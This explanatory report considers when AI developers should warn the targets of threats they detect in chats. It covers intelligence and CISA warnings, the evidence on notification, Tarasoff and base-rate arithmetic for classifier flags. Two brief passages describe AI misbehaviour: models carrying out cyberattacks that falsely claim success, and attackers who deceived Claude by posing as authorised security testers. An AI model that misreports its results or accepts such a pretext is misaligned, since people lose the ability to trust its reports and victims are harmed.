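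Intelligence agencies often warn people through an intermediary. In 2019 Norwegian officers moved Iyad el-Baghdadi, a Palestinian activist and critic of the Saudi government living in Oslo, to a secure location and told him that he faced a threat from Saudi Arabia. The Guardian reported that the tip came from the CIA. He had no relationship with the CIA, but he had reason to believe police from the country that had given him asylum. In March 2024 the United States, citing the duty to warn, told Russia that terrorists might attack a concert or other large gathering in Moscow. Concertgoers depended on the Russian government to act on the warning, but it distrusted the United States, and Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

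The best-known case involving the directive is that of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in Virginia. Saudi agents killed him in their country's consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. The Washington Post reported soon afterwards that American intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. The directive covers kidnapping plots, so the agencies should have either warned him or recorded a reason not to.

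The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out whether US intelligence agencies had known of a threat to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and warned him. The Committee to Protect Journalists joined the case. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had relevant records, arguing that even acknowledging them would reveal whether they had intelligence about the threat. A State Department spokesman had said publicly that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance, and the plaintiffs argued that this made the secrecy pointless. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agencies, holding that the State Department could not give up secrecy on their behalf.

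The court did not decide whether anyone had broken the directive. Outsiders still don't know whether the agencies had a duty to warn Khashoggi, let alone whether they met it. An AI developer's promise to notify victims "as appropriate" has a similar weakness, because outsiders can't tell when the developer has broken it.

### Notices from cybersecurity agencies

The American cybersecurity agency CISA began warning organisations about imminent ransomware attacks in late 2022. Criminals usually lock a network's files hours or days after breaking in. Security researchers, internet companies and others who spot a break-in during that gap tip off CISA, whose regional staff contact the victim. If the victim is abroad, CISA works through that country's cybersecurity agency. Organisations do not need to sign up to be warned.

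Going through CISA is probably the most natural route for an AI developer that finds a hacker inside a company's network. The developer supplies the evidence, and a local official from a recognisable agency contacts the company. Since 2021 CISA has also had a power that developers lack. When it has only the network address of a vulnerable critical-infrastructure system, it can subpoena the internet provider for the identity of the customer who runs it.

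However, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme depended heavily on one official, who resigned in December 2025 after the government ordered a transfer to another agency. A developer that relied on CISA to pass on its warnings would need to know that someone there was still delivering them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning. An organisation registers its web domains and network addresses, and the centre searches public, commercial and confidential sources for reports of infections, suspicious activity or exposed software involving them. It emails the organisation when it finds a match. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the heads of Britain's largest companies asking them to join, so presumably many of those companies had not yet done so.

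The centre then began testing a second service, Proactive Notifications, for organisations that have not registered. The security firm Netcraft scans the internet for British systems running vulnerable software and emails their owners. The centre published a description of these emails so that recipients could recognise them. The emails come from a Netcraft address, contain no attachments and never ask for money or personal details.

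## Do warnings reduce harm, and when do they backfire?

Randomised experiments have confirmed that emailing strangers about security holes in their systems gets some of them to act sooner. But many recipients never read the message, including nearly all of those in one large trial. Researchers know much less about the effects of warning people who are being watched, deceived or threatened. The best-known study of a legal duty to warn suggests that the duty led to more killings, although there are good reasons to doubt this.

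### Emails about insecure systems

One of the first large experiments on warnings followed the public disclosure, on April 7, 2014, of Heartbleed, a software bug that let attackers steal encryption keys from web servers. On April 24, a team of academic researchers scanned the internet for computers that were still vulnerable and looked up the contact address for each network. They split the addresses into two groups at random and emailed the first group on April 28 and the second on May 7, so for nine days they could compare networks that had been warned with networks that had not.

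Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had begun patching their computers, compared with 10.8% of the second. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second group caught up after receiving its own emails, and both levelled off at around 57%. The warning made people act faster. We can't tell from the experiment whether the warning also increased the number who eventually acted, because both groups had received it by the time the figures levelled off.

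More than 77% of the contacts never replied, but 59% of these silent contacts had started patching within three weeks. An AI developer shouldn't assume that a warning failed just because the victim didn't reply.

Many site owners fixed only part of the problem. Patching stopped further theft, but attackers might already have copied a site's encryption key, so owners also needed to replace the key and its certificate. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only about 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which gave them no protection. A company that learns of a break-in from an AI developer could make the same mistake by fixing the vulnerability but leaving the stolen passwords in use.

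Later trials were more discouraging. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) sent 35,832 reports about flaws in websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still open to attack. On these figures, reports that someone read can account for fixes at only about 2% of the sites, so most of the sites that became safe were fixed for other reasons.

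Another team contacted thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet, varying the recipient, the level of detail and whether the message was translated. Writing directly to the network's listed contact with full details in the email worked best, but most recipients still did nothing.

*Make notifications great again* lists the main reasons messages fail: the sender can't find the right person, or the recipient distrusts, overlooks or misunderstands the message. These problems get worse as the number of messages grows. Spam filters also stop many emails. Researchers used telephone calls and social media in a trial covering more than 24,000 web domains, but found no clearly better channel.

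Public announcements miss people too. *Survey: 'Heartbleed' spooks 39 pct of Web surfers* (2014) describes a Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults about the Heartbleed security bug. In the poll, 39% of internet users had changed passwords or closed accounts because of the bug, but 36% had never heard of it. Heartbleed was front-page news, and a threat intelligence report from an AI developer reaches far fewer people.

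One alternative is to make the warning impossible to ignore. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) examines quarantine, in which an internet provider cuts off a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. An AI developer can't disconnect a target's computers. It can cut off the attacker's access to the model, but that doesn't alert the target.

### Warnings of a break-in under way

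When an AI developer detects misuse, the attacker may already be inside the target's network. The closest comparison is CISA's programme to warn organisations of imminent ransomware attacks. Romans's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* reports that CISA notified more than 60 organisations in the first months of 2023 and confirmed that "many" of them removed the intruders before any files were locked or stolen.

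By August 2025, CISA had sent more than 4,300 pre-ransomware notices. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that a CISA official estimated the damage averted at $9 billion. That averages about $2.1 million per notice, but the savings were probably very uneven. The trade publication HIPAA Journal reports that one notice to a mass transport organisation prevented an attack that would have cost an estimated $350 million, while other notices arrived after the criminals had locked the files.

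These results are encouraging but are much weaker evidence than the Heartbleed experiment. CISA had no control group, and its estimate depends on guesses about what each attack would have cost and whether the victim would have noticed it anyway. A controlled trial would be hard to justify, because it would mean withholding warnings from half the victims. Still, it is easy to see how the warnings help, since an organisation that knows about an intruder can remove it.

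### Notices to people whose data was stolen

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Because the states acted at different times, economists can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose source was known, so the laws probably reduced identity theft overall by closer to 2%.

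Romanosky and colleagues suggest two ways the laws could work. People who receive a notice can cancel cards or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. Only the first effect is relevant to whether warnings help the people who get them, but the overall figure combines both.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses about twenty years of data from every US state to compare each state that adopted a notification rule with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it beforehand. Basic notice requirements reduced reports of identity theft by roughly 3–5%, and requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%. This is some reason for an AI developer to tell an authority as well as the target.

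Kesari also found that reports rose by about 5% where companies had to send notices even if they judged the risk to be low. This may be because people who get too many notices stop reading them. Or the notices may have prompted people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the rise would partly reflect the warnings working.

Other researchers disagree about whether the laws have any effect. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in misuse of the stolen data. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, and were more likely to appoint executives with technical expertise.

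The laws are also supposed to put pressure on companies by making customers angry enough to leave. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this at the American retailer Home Depot, which lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared sales at 188 stores within three miles of a branch of its main rival with sales at 114 stores farther away. They found no sign that customers had switched, but their margin of error was wide enough that sales could have fallen by more than 10%. An AI developer's warning doesn't depend on this pressure, because it is meant to help the target protect itself.

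Notices probably prevent a small share of identity theft. Most recipients can't get their data back and can take only a few precautions. An AI developer that interrupted a theft early could achieve more by warning the company that held the data.

### Warnings about violence

California's *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976 required therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Many states then adopted similar rules, while others only allowed therapists to warn the person threatened. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) found that the mandatory rules increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

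In an earlier version of the work, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), Edwards compared homicide rates within each state before and after it adopted a rule, using data from 1981 to 2003 and controlling for factors such as unemployment, drug use and police spending. Laws that only allowed warnings had no clear effect. The increase in homicides was larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers. Therapists have to warn only about identifiable victims, so this is what one would expect if patients were responsible. The laws did not predict manslaughter rates and had little relation to car theft, larceny or robbery, so it is less likely that Edwards had just picked up a general rise in crime.

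The proposed explanation is that patients who know a therapist might report them hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment. Therapists might also turn away dangerous patients or avoid asking about violence. Edwards did not test which of these happened. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. But Edwards concedes that therapists had an incentive to exaggerate the harm done by a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

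The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that this group committed about 50% more. Edwards points out that the rules could also affect people they deterred from seeking treatment, but even then the increase would have to be very large.

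It is also unclear which states had a mandatory rule. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) notes that Edwards counted 33 such states and another review counted 27. It also cites a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. If therapists don't know whether they must warn or only may, it is odd that mandatory and permissive laws should have such different effects.

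Even if Edwards is right, the killings increased because of how patients and therapists reacted to the law, so the increase is weak evidence on whether a warning helps the person who receives it. But AI developers should take seriously the possibility that their users would react badly too. A user who fears being reported can switch to a model that runs on their own computer much more easily than a patient can find another therapist, and no developer would then see the threat.

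The best evidence on how warnings affect the people warned is a small set of interviews. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* (Binder and McNiel, 1996) reports interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a warning. In almost half the cases the psychiatrist couldn't reach the intended victim and told only the police. Nearly three quarters of the victims they did reach already knew about the threat.

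The most common reaction was anxiety mixed with gratitude, and most of those warned said they would change their behaviour to be safer. The next most common was denial that the patient would ever hurt them. The psychiatrists mostly thought the warning had little effect on the patient's treatment or even improved it, which is some evidence against Edwards's explanation. But these are the psychiatrists' impressions of a few cases, and they don't show whether any warning prevented an attack.

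A developer that relies on the police to warn the target can't assume that a referral will lead to a warning. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1998–99 survey of police officers in Michigan and North Carolina in which only 24% said their station had a policy on when and how to warn a violent patient's potential victims, although 45% of stations had received at least one report about such a patient from a therapist. Procedures may have improved since then.

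### People under surveillance and victims of fraud

There seems to be no controlled study of what people do after a spyware warning. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have together warned many thousands of people, but their announcements mostly describe the attacks and who was targeted. Some recipients had experts examine their phones, but we don't know how many others ignored the warning, or how many changed their habits without telling anyone. A warning also doesn't necessarily make the attacker give up. Apple has warned one Turkish journalist several times.

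Fraud is different because the victim may trust the attacker more than the person giving the warning. Researchers have tested warning people about a scam before anyone tries it on them. It is harder to convince someone who has spent weeks talking to an invented partner on a dating app, and an unexpected email from an AI company might look like the real scam. The people in San Francisco who refused to believe that a patient would hurt them may be the closest comparison. If so, fraud victims would be more likely to believe a warning from their bank, or one with evidence they could check, such as the same photograph appearing under several names.

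### How a warning can do damage

A warning can tip off the attacker. An intruder who notices that a company has changed one password may steal everything within reach or switch to a hidden way back in. Google's practice of delaying and batching its warnings works reasonably well for slow espionage but badly for ransomware. DeGrazia reports that criminals can take full control of a network within eight or nine minutes of getting in, while CISA takes up to an hour to send its fastest notices and usually sends the rest the same day. In a fast attack, it is better to tell the victim at once about every stolen credential and hidden access point the developer knows of, so that the victim can shut them all off at the same time, although the developer may not know about every one.

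A warning may also ruin a police investigation, because a suspect who learns of it can destroy evidence or disappear. The usual remedy is to let the police ask for a delay. This is reasonable if they are watching the suspect closely enough to step in, but otherwise the target remains in danger without knowing it. A fixed limit on the delay would reduce the danger, provided someone is responsible for sending the warning when the delay ends.

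A warning about domestic violence can provoke the partner it concerns if the target confronts them or they see the message on a shared phone. Weinstock, Bonnici and Seroussi argue that in rare situations warning the victim is likely to increase the danger, and that a therapist should then protect the victim in another way and record why. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that California law allows this. But a therapist knows the patient and can change the treatment or seek to have the patient committed to hospital, whereas a developer has only the conversation and can do little besides close the account and call the police. The developer's best option is probably to ask a domestic violence organisation to contact the target safely, but it would have to find one nearby that will take the case.

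Therapists can also reduce the damage by discussing the warning with the patient first. According to Johnson and colleagues, therapists who did this reported either no effect or a good effect on the relationship, while warnings given without discussion harmed it. A developer can't safely do the same, because a stalker or hacker who hears about the warning first has time to act before the target does.

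Some people can do nothing with a warning except worry. Developers can address this by including specific steps and the number of someone who can help, as Apple does with Access Now's helpline. This helps a journalist in London who can replace a phone and call a lawyer much more than it helps a Chinese citizen whose own police are the threat, and who could attract attention by calling a foreign helpline.

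If the attacker controls the target's email, a warning sent there reaches the attacker. The developer can often tell from its records which accounts are compromised and use another channel, such as a phone call, a letter or a message through the phone's maker. This works when another channel exists, as it usually does for an organisation, but the developer may know an individual only by the compromised address.

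Finally, scammers can imitate warnings. Apple's rule against links and password requests helps recipients who know about it to recognise a fake. Recipients can also check a message by calling the sender on a number they find themselves. Neither remedy helps people who panic and click, and senders of real warnings must still convince recipients that they are genuine. Some organisations suspected that CISA's notices were a scam, even though CISA is a government agency with local staff. An AI company would probably face more suspicion, because few people would expect a call from a company they have never dealt with.

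### Which targets the evidence covers

The evidence on warnings is strongest for organisations under attack by hackers. However, the only randomised experiments tested warnings about insecure systems, whose flaws might never have been exploited. An AI developer can often tell a victim which password the intruder is using and which files were taken, so its warnings would probably be more convincing than the emails researchers sent in those experiments. It would also have far fewer victims to warn, so it could telephone each one. It would still have to find the right person and explain more than the first fix.

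The evidence on whether warnings help people facing violence is weak and mixed. Many of the people psychiatrists warned planned to take precautions, but most already knew of the danger. An AI developer would probably find more people who didn't know, since a user may tell a chatbot about a plan without ever threatening the victim. Its warnings could therefore be more useful than a therapist's, but they could also be wrong more often because the developer knows less about the user.

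The evidence is weak for people under surveillance and for fraud victims too. Confirmed spyware infections show that some warnings are correct and that recipients act on them, but not that recipients ended up safer. Most of those warnings also came from companies the recipients already used. The main difficulty with fraud victims is persuading them, and they initially trust an AI developer less than a bank.

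None of these studies covers people whose photographs someone has used to make sexual images. A warning could help these people get copies removed before the images spread, but it could also be how they learn that the images exist. Nobody has measured how often such a warning does more good than harm.

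## How sure must a developer be before it warns?

How sure a developer must be before it warns someone depends on how much a correct warning would help and how much a false one would hurt. Nearly all warnings would be false if the developer sent one every time its software flagged a conversation, but if it waited until it was certain, it would say nothing in most of the cases where someone was in danger. For a private warning to someone whose life may be at risk, a one-in-twenty chance that the danger is real could be enough.

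### Why most flags are false

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 100 million accounts, 100 of which belong to dangerous people. Its classifier flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the rest. Staff then review every flag, keeping 80% of the correct ones and 0.1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
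| All accounts | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept after human review | 72 | about 100 | 42% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, but there are a million harmless users for every dangerous one, so false flags far outnumber true ones. After review, 100 harmless people are still on the list. The classifier missed 10 dangerous people and the reviewers dismissed another 18, so 28 dangerous people are not on it.

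The 42% depends heavily on the reviewers. If they kept 1% of the false flags, 1,000 harmless people would remain and only about 7% of the cases would be real. The example probably overestimates the reviewers' accuracy, because harmless conversations that a classifier wrongly flags tend to look dangerous to people too. The result also depends on the number of dangerous users, which nobody knows. If the example had 1,000 of them, 88% of the remaining cases would be real.

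Repeated flags on one account are weaker evidence than they seem. According to a lawsuit cited in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), Google flagged a man's account with its Gemini chatbot 38 times in five weeks before he took his own life. He was in danger, but a novelist writing a thriller could collect as many flags, because a classifier that mistook the novelist's work for a threat once would keep making the same mistake. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that begins only when a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. In the example, this would screen out about 99,900 of the 100,000 false alarms.

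### When a warning is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of a correct warning and C the cost of a false one. A warning has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The developer should warn when the benefit is larger, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

If a correct warning does twenty times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. In the example, cases that survive review are well above it, at 42%. An unreviewed flag, at 0.09%, would justify a warning only if a correct warning did more than 1,100 times as much good as a false one did harm.

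B is the difference the warning makes, so it is smaller if the target probably won't read the message or already knows. In the rare cases where a correct warning would put the target in more danger, B is negative and no amount of certainty justifies sending it. C includes the target's fear, any harm to an innocent user and a lower chance that the next warning will be believed.

The ratios in this table are guesses, but they show how far the threshold can move.

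| Case and response | Possible innocent explanation | B divided by C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in a company's network: call the company | Authorised security test | 100 | 1% |
| Romance scam: message the victim through their bank | Someone writing fiction | 50 | 2% |
| Threat to a former wife: warn her privately | Venting or fiction | 20 | 5% |
| Sexual images made from a photograph: tell the person shown | That person agreed to it | 4 | 20% |
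| Threat to a former wife: send police to the user | Venting or fiction | 3 | 25% |
| Dossier on a dissident at home: message the dissident | Academic research | 1 | 50% |

A company that receives a false warning may lose an afternoon checking its logs, so even a 1% chance of a break-in is worth a phone call. A developer needs to be much surer before it warns a dissident, because a message from abroad could attract police attention whether or not the warning is correct.

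The two rows about the former wife concern the same threat, but a false police visit is much worse for the user than a false private warning. Officers might search his home, arrest him or even shoot him. Suppose a correct private warning has a value of 20 and a false one −1. A correct police visit has a value of 30, since officers can detain him, but a false one has a value of −10. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the visit is better than doing nothing when p is above 25%. It is better than a private warning only when 40p − 10 exceeds 21p − 1, which requires p to be above about 47%. At 42%, the developer would do better to warn her than to send the police.

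Other numbers could reverse this. If she guessed who the warning was about and stopped him from seeing their children, a false warning might harm him nearly as much as a police visit. A developer can also warn the target and tell the police. But OpenAI's policy on violence has a threshold only for telling the police. If false private warnings usually do less damage than false reports to the police, warning the target should still make sense in some cases below that threshold.

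OpenAI does take the harm from false alarms seriously. A spokeswoman said that it tries to avoid unintended consequences from overly broad referrals to the police (CGTN, 2026). Anthropic seems to have used a low threshold for reporting when it was the target. In 2026 it filed at least nine police reports about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five concerned threats that users made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. This may have been reasonable, since a real attack could have killed someone. But the same reasoning applies to threats against strangers, and Anthropic has not said what threshold it uses for those threats.

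The formula compares warning now with never warning, but a developer can also investigate further. If another hour of review could change the developer's estimate from 5% to either 1% or 60%, the review is worth doing unless the attack is already under way.

### How well people and software predict violence

Lior points out that it is hard to show that even trained psychotherapists can predict violence accurately, and the staff who review conversations for an AI company are usually not clinicians. Many clinicians use structured tools that score risk factors such as past offences, drug use and current symptoms. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis in which a median of about 41% of people these tools rated high risk went on to commit violence, and more than 90% of those rated low risk did not.

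These tools do much worse where violence is rare. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* gives figures for OxMIV, an online calculator of the risk that someone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder will commit a violent crime. OxMIV flags 62% of those who do and clears 94% of those who don't, yet only 11% of the people it flags go on to commit such a crime. These figures imply that a little over 1% of the patients committed a violent crime. A tool with the same accuracy, applied to the 100 million accounts in the example, would flag 62 of the dangerous users and six million harmless ones.

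A high success rate at identifying low-risk people is weak evidence that a developer can identify dangerous ones. If a developer had 100 million users and 100 of them were dangerous, it could declare them all harmless and be right 99.9999% of the time.

*The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* argues one side of a debate about the HCR-20, a widely used checklist. It contends that the checklist produces many more false alarms than correct predictions, and that random combinations of risk factors work as well as those in standard tools. It also objects to a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen violent person above a randomly chosen non-violent one. A tool can do well on this measure and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

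*Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes that researchers have tested the tools mostly on offenders and forensic patients, and less on the general public. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reports uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence even for people leaving secure hospitals, where staff use such tools routinely. The tools also use details of a person's history, such as their age at first offence, that an AI developer rarely knows.

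*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of whether conversations with AI companions were harmful. The worst labelled 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful, a false positive rate of 90%. The best had a rate of 3%, which would still produce three million false flags in 100 million safe conversations. The models did especially badly on manipulation and aggression, where the harm was often implicit.

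Role-play can also mislead these models. When *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used a language model to look for chatbots claiming to have a body, the model flagged 26.7% of replies in one set of conversations, possibly because it took stage directions literally. A model that makes this mistake might read a user's "I pick up the knife" as a confession. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) adds that models struggle to interpret what is happening offline, and that people often disagree about what counts as violent content.

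None of these three studies followed users to see who later hurt someone, so they don't measure how well a model would predict violence. Newer models are probably better at recognising fiction. But even a model that interpreted every conversation correctly couldn't tell from the text alone whether a user owns a gun.

Missed cases are even harder to measure than false alarms. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations to look for suicide or self-harm risks that the chatbot's safeguards had missed. The study uses the "rule of three", which says that if a sample of n conversations contains no missed cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 600 conversations that limit is 0.5%, which is compatible with 500,000 missed cases in 100 million conversations. To show that the rate was below one in a million, reviewers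 would have to read three million conversations and find no missed cases. Sometimes a developer learns of a miss only after an attack. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account when the attacker's name became public, O'Leary told Canada's AI minister.

### Violent talk and break-ins

A developer that reads a user's messages about violence has to guess what the user will do. People discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", as OpenAI puts it, and the same sentence could be any of these.

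A case in Florida had unusually strong evidence. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described her hobbies and the places she went, and planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility and shoot her if she rejected him (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, though his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

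OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and the FBI passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May 2026. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Police then visited the woman, who was 21. She said he had been jealous and controlling, and kept contacting her from numbers generated by phone apps. She had saved screenshots of many of the messages, some of them threatening. He later pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation.

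The woman had evidence that OpenAI could not see. A target often knows whether the user has a history of violence, owns a weapon or has been following them, so contacting the target can help establish whether the danger is real. Developers therefore have a reason to contact targets at a lower probability of danger than the police would need for an arrest, provided they use the first message to ask about the target's safety and don't present the threat as certain.

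With a break-in, the harm may already have happened. If the logs show a server returning thousands of customer records in response to a stolen password, the developer has to work out whether the records are real and whether the user had permission to take them, but it doesn't need to predict anything.

Permission matters because companies pay security testers to attack them. A tester's session can look just like a criminal's, and the developer can't see the contract that makes it legal. The user's word is poor evidence, since the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. A call to the company would usually establish within minutes whether it had authorised the attack. The developer should find its own contact there, because a number supplied by the user might lead to an accomplice. The main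 harm from a false alarm is that it could spoil a test of whether the company's staff notice an attack.

Attackers also exaggerate, to impress buyers or frighten victims. A criminal may present old data as a new theft, or practise on a copy of a company's website and call it the real one. Models carrying out attacks have also falsely claimed success. A server's responses are better evidence than the user's or model's account of them, and a developer can check whether a few of the records match public details. The developer may still see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* explains that attackers combine AI with other tools and sometimes use several models. One developer might therefore see the reconnaissance but never learn whether the break-in succeeded.

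### What the companies publish about their accuracy

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That total is close to the 172 cases left after review in the example, but the similarity is not evidence of how many referrals were real. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI has also not promised to publish the number of bans or chats that it ends automatically.

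According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, which reversed about 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be well above 0.4%, because most people who lost an account never appealed. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from unsupported countries, and gives no separate figures for violence, so the totals are weak evidence of how often a warning would be wrong.

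Better software can reduce false alarms without missing many more real cases. OpenAI tested a new detector for images of child sexual abuse on pictures that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), it found nearly as many abusive images as before while sending 48% fewer images to human reviewers, and the share of those images that showed abuse roughly doubled. Violent intent will be harder to detect this way, because an abusive image is itself the evidence, whereas someone may write a violent sentence without intending violence.

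At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the 100,000 flags in the example would also take about eight people a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review. A warning delayed by such a backlog may be accurate but arrive too late.

### "Imminent", "credible" and "specific"

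Companies and governments state their thresholds in words rather than percentages. OpenAI refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, while the American intelligence agencies' duty to warn requires "credible and specific" information. "Imminent", "credible" and "specific" each exclude different cases.

"Imminent" excludes dangers that are weeks or months away. This makes some sense for an emergency call to the police, who can't guard someone indefinitely, but less for a warning, because a target with a month's notice can move house or seek a protective order, while one with an hour's notice can do little except leave. The Tumbler Ridge shootings took place more than seven months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account, according to Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Deadlines can also mislead. The Florida man appears to have set his in March, so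 it had probably passed when the sheriff received his messages in May, but he was still harassing the woman.

"Credible" can mean that the user means the threat or that he can carry it out. If the Florida man had no guns, his plan was less credible in the second sense, though he could have bought one. Reviewers may also look for something narrower than the rule requires. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI looked for planning, although The Independent reports that its threshold referred to a risk. An impulsive person can be a serious risk without planning anything.

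"Credible" also doesn't specify how likely a threat must be, so two reviewers might agree that a threat has a 10% chance of being real and disagree about whether it is credible. On the ratios used above, 10% is enough for a private warning but too little for a police visit. A developer could ask reviewers to write down a probability, then check how many of the cases they rated at 10% turned out to be real. It would need the police or the targets to tell it what happened.

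Requiring a threat to be "specific" excludes threats that lack details, but the details that matter depend on the response. A private warning requires a target whom the developer can identify, but not a weapon or a date. A rule that demanded all three would exclude a threat from a man who names his former wife and says only that he will take revenge on her. The police can act with less detail, because they can visit the user without knowing whom he means to attack. In a computer break-in, the logs may give the exact address of a server without showing who owns the data on it. If the address belongs to a hosting company with thousands of customers, the developer would have to ask the company to pass the warning on.

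## Why must therapists protect people their patients threaten?

American law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. In 1976 California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists, because they have a professional relationship with the patient and may be the only people who know what he intends to do. Most states now have some version of the rule. They differ on whom it protects and on whether therapists are required to disclose a threat or only allowed to.

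### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar was seeing a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. According to a lower court's opinion, he told Moore in a session on August 18 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

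Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told two campus police officers, then wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers took Poddar into custody but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar.

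Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home. The brother would have been unlikely to agree if he had known about the threat. On October 27, shortly after she returned, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

Her parents sued the therapists, the university and the police. The facts above are the parents' allegations, as the California Supreme Court described them in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim. The parents could not recover damages for the failure to confine Poddar, because a California statute protected public employees from liability for that decision. This left the failure to warn, which may be partly why people remember *Tarasoff*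 as a case about warnings.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The California Supreme Court ruled twice. Its first ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (December 1974), held that a therapist must give a warning if they determine, or should determine, that it is essential to avert danger from a patient. The court relied mainly on the relationship between therapist and patient, but it also argued that the therapists and police had made things worse. Poddar broke off treatment after the police detained him, and the judges thought that treatment might have led him to abandon his plan. The full text in FindLaw's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* explains that, on this argument, the police could also be liable for not warning Tarasoff.

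The court then reheard the case and replaced this opinion in July 1976. Under the new ruling, a therapist has to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, warning someone likely to tell the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court dropped the argument about the failed confinement and found the police not liable because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

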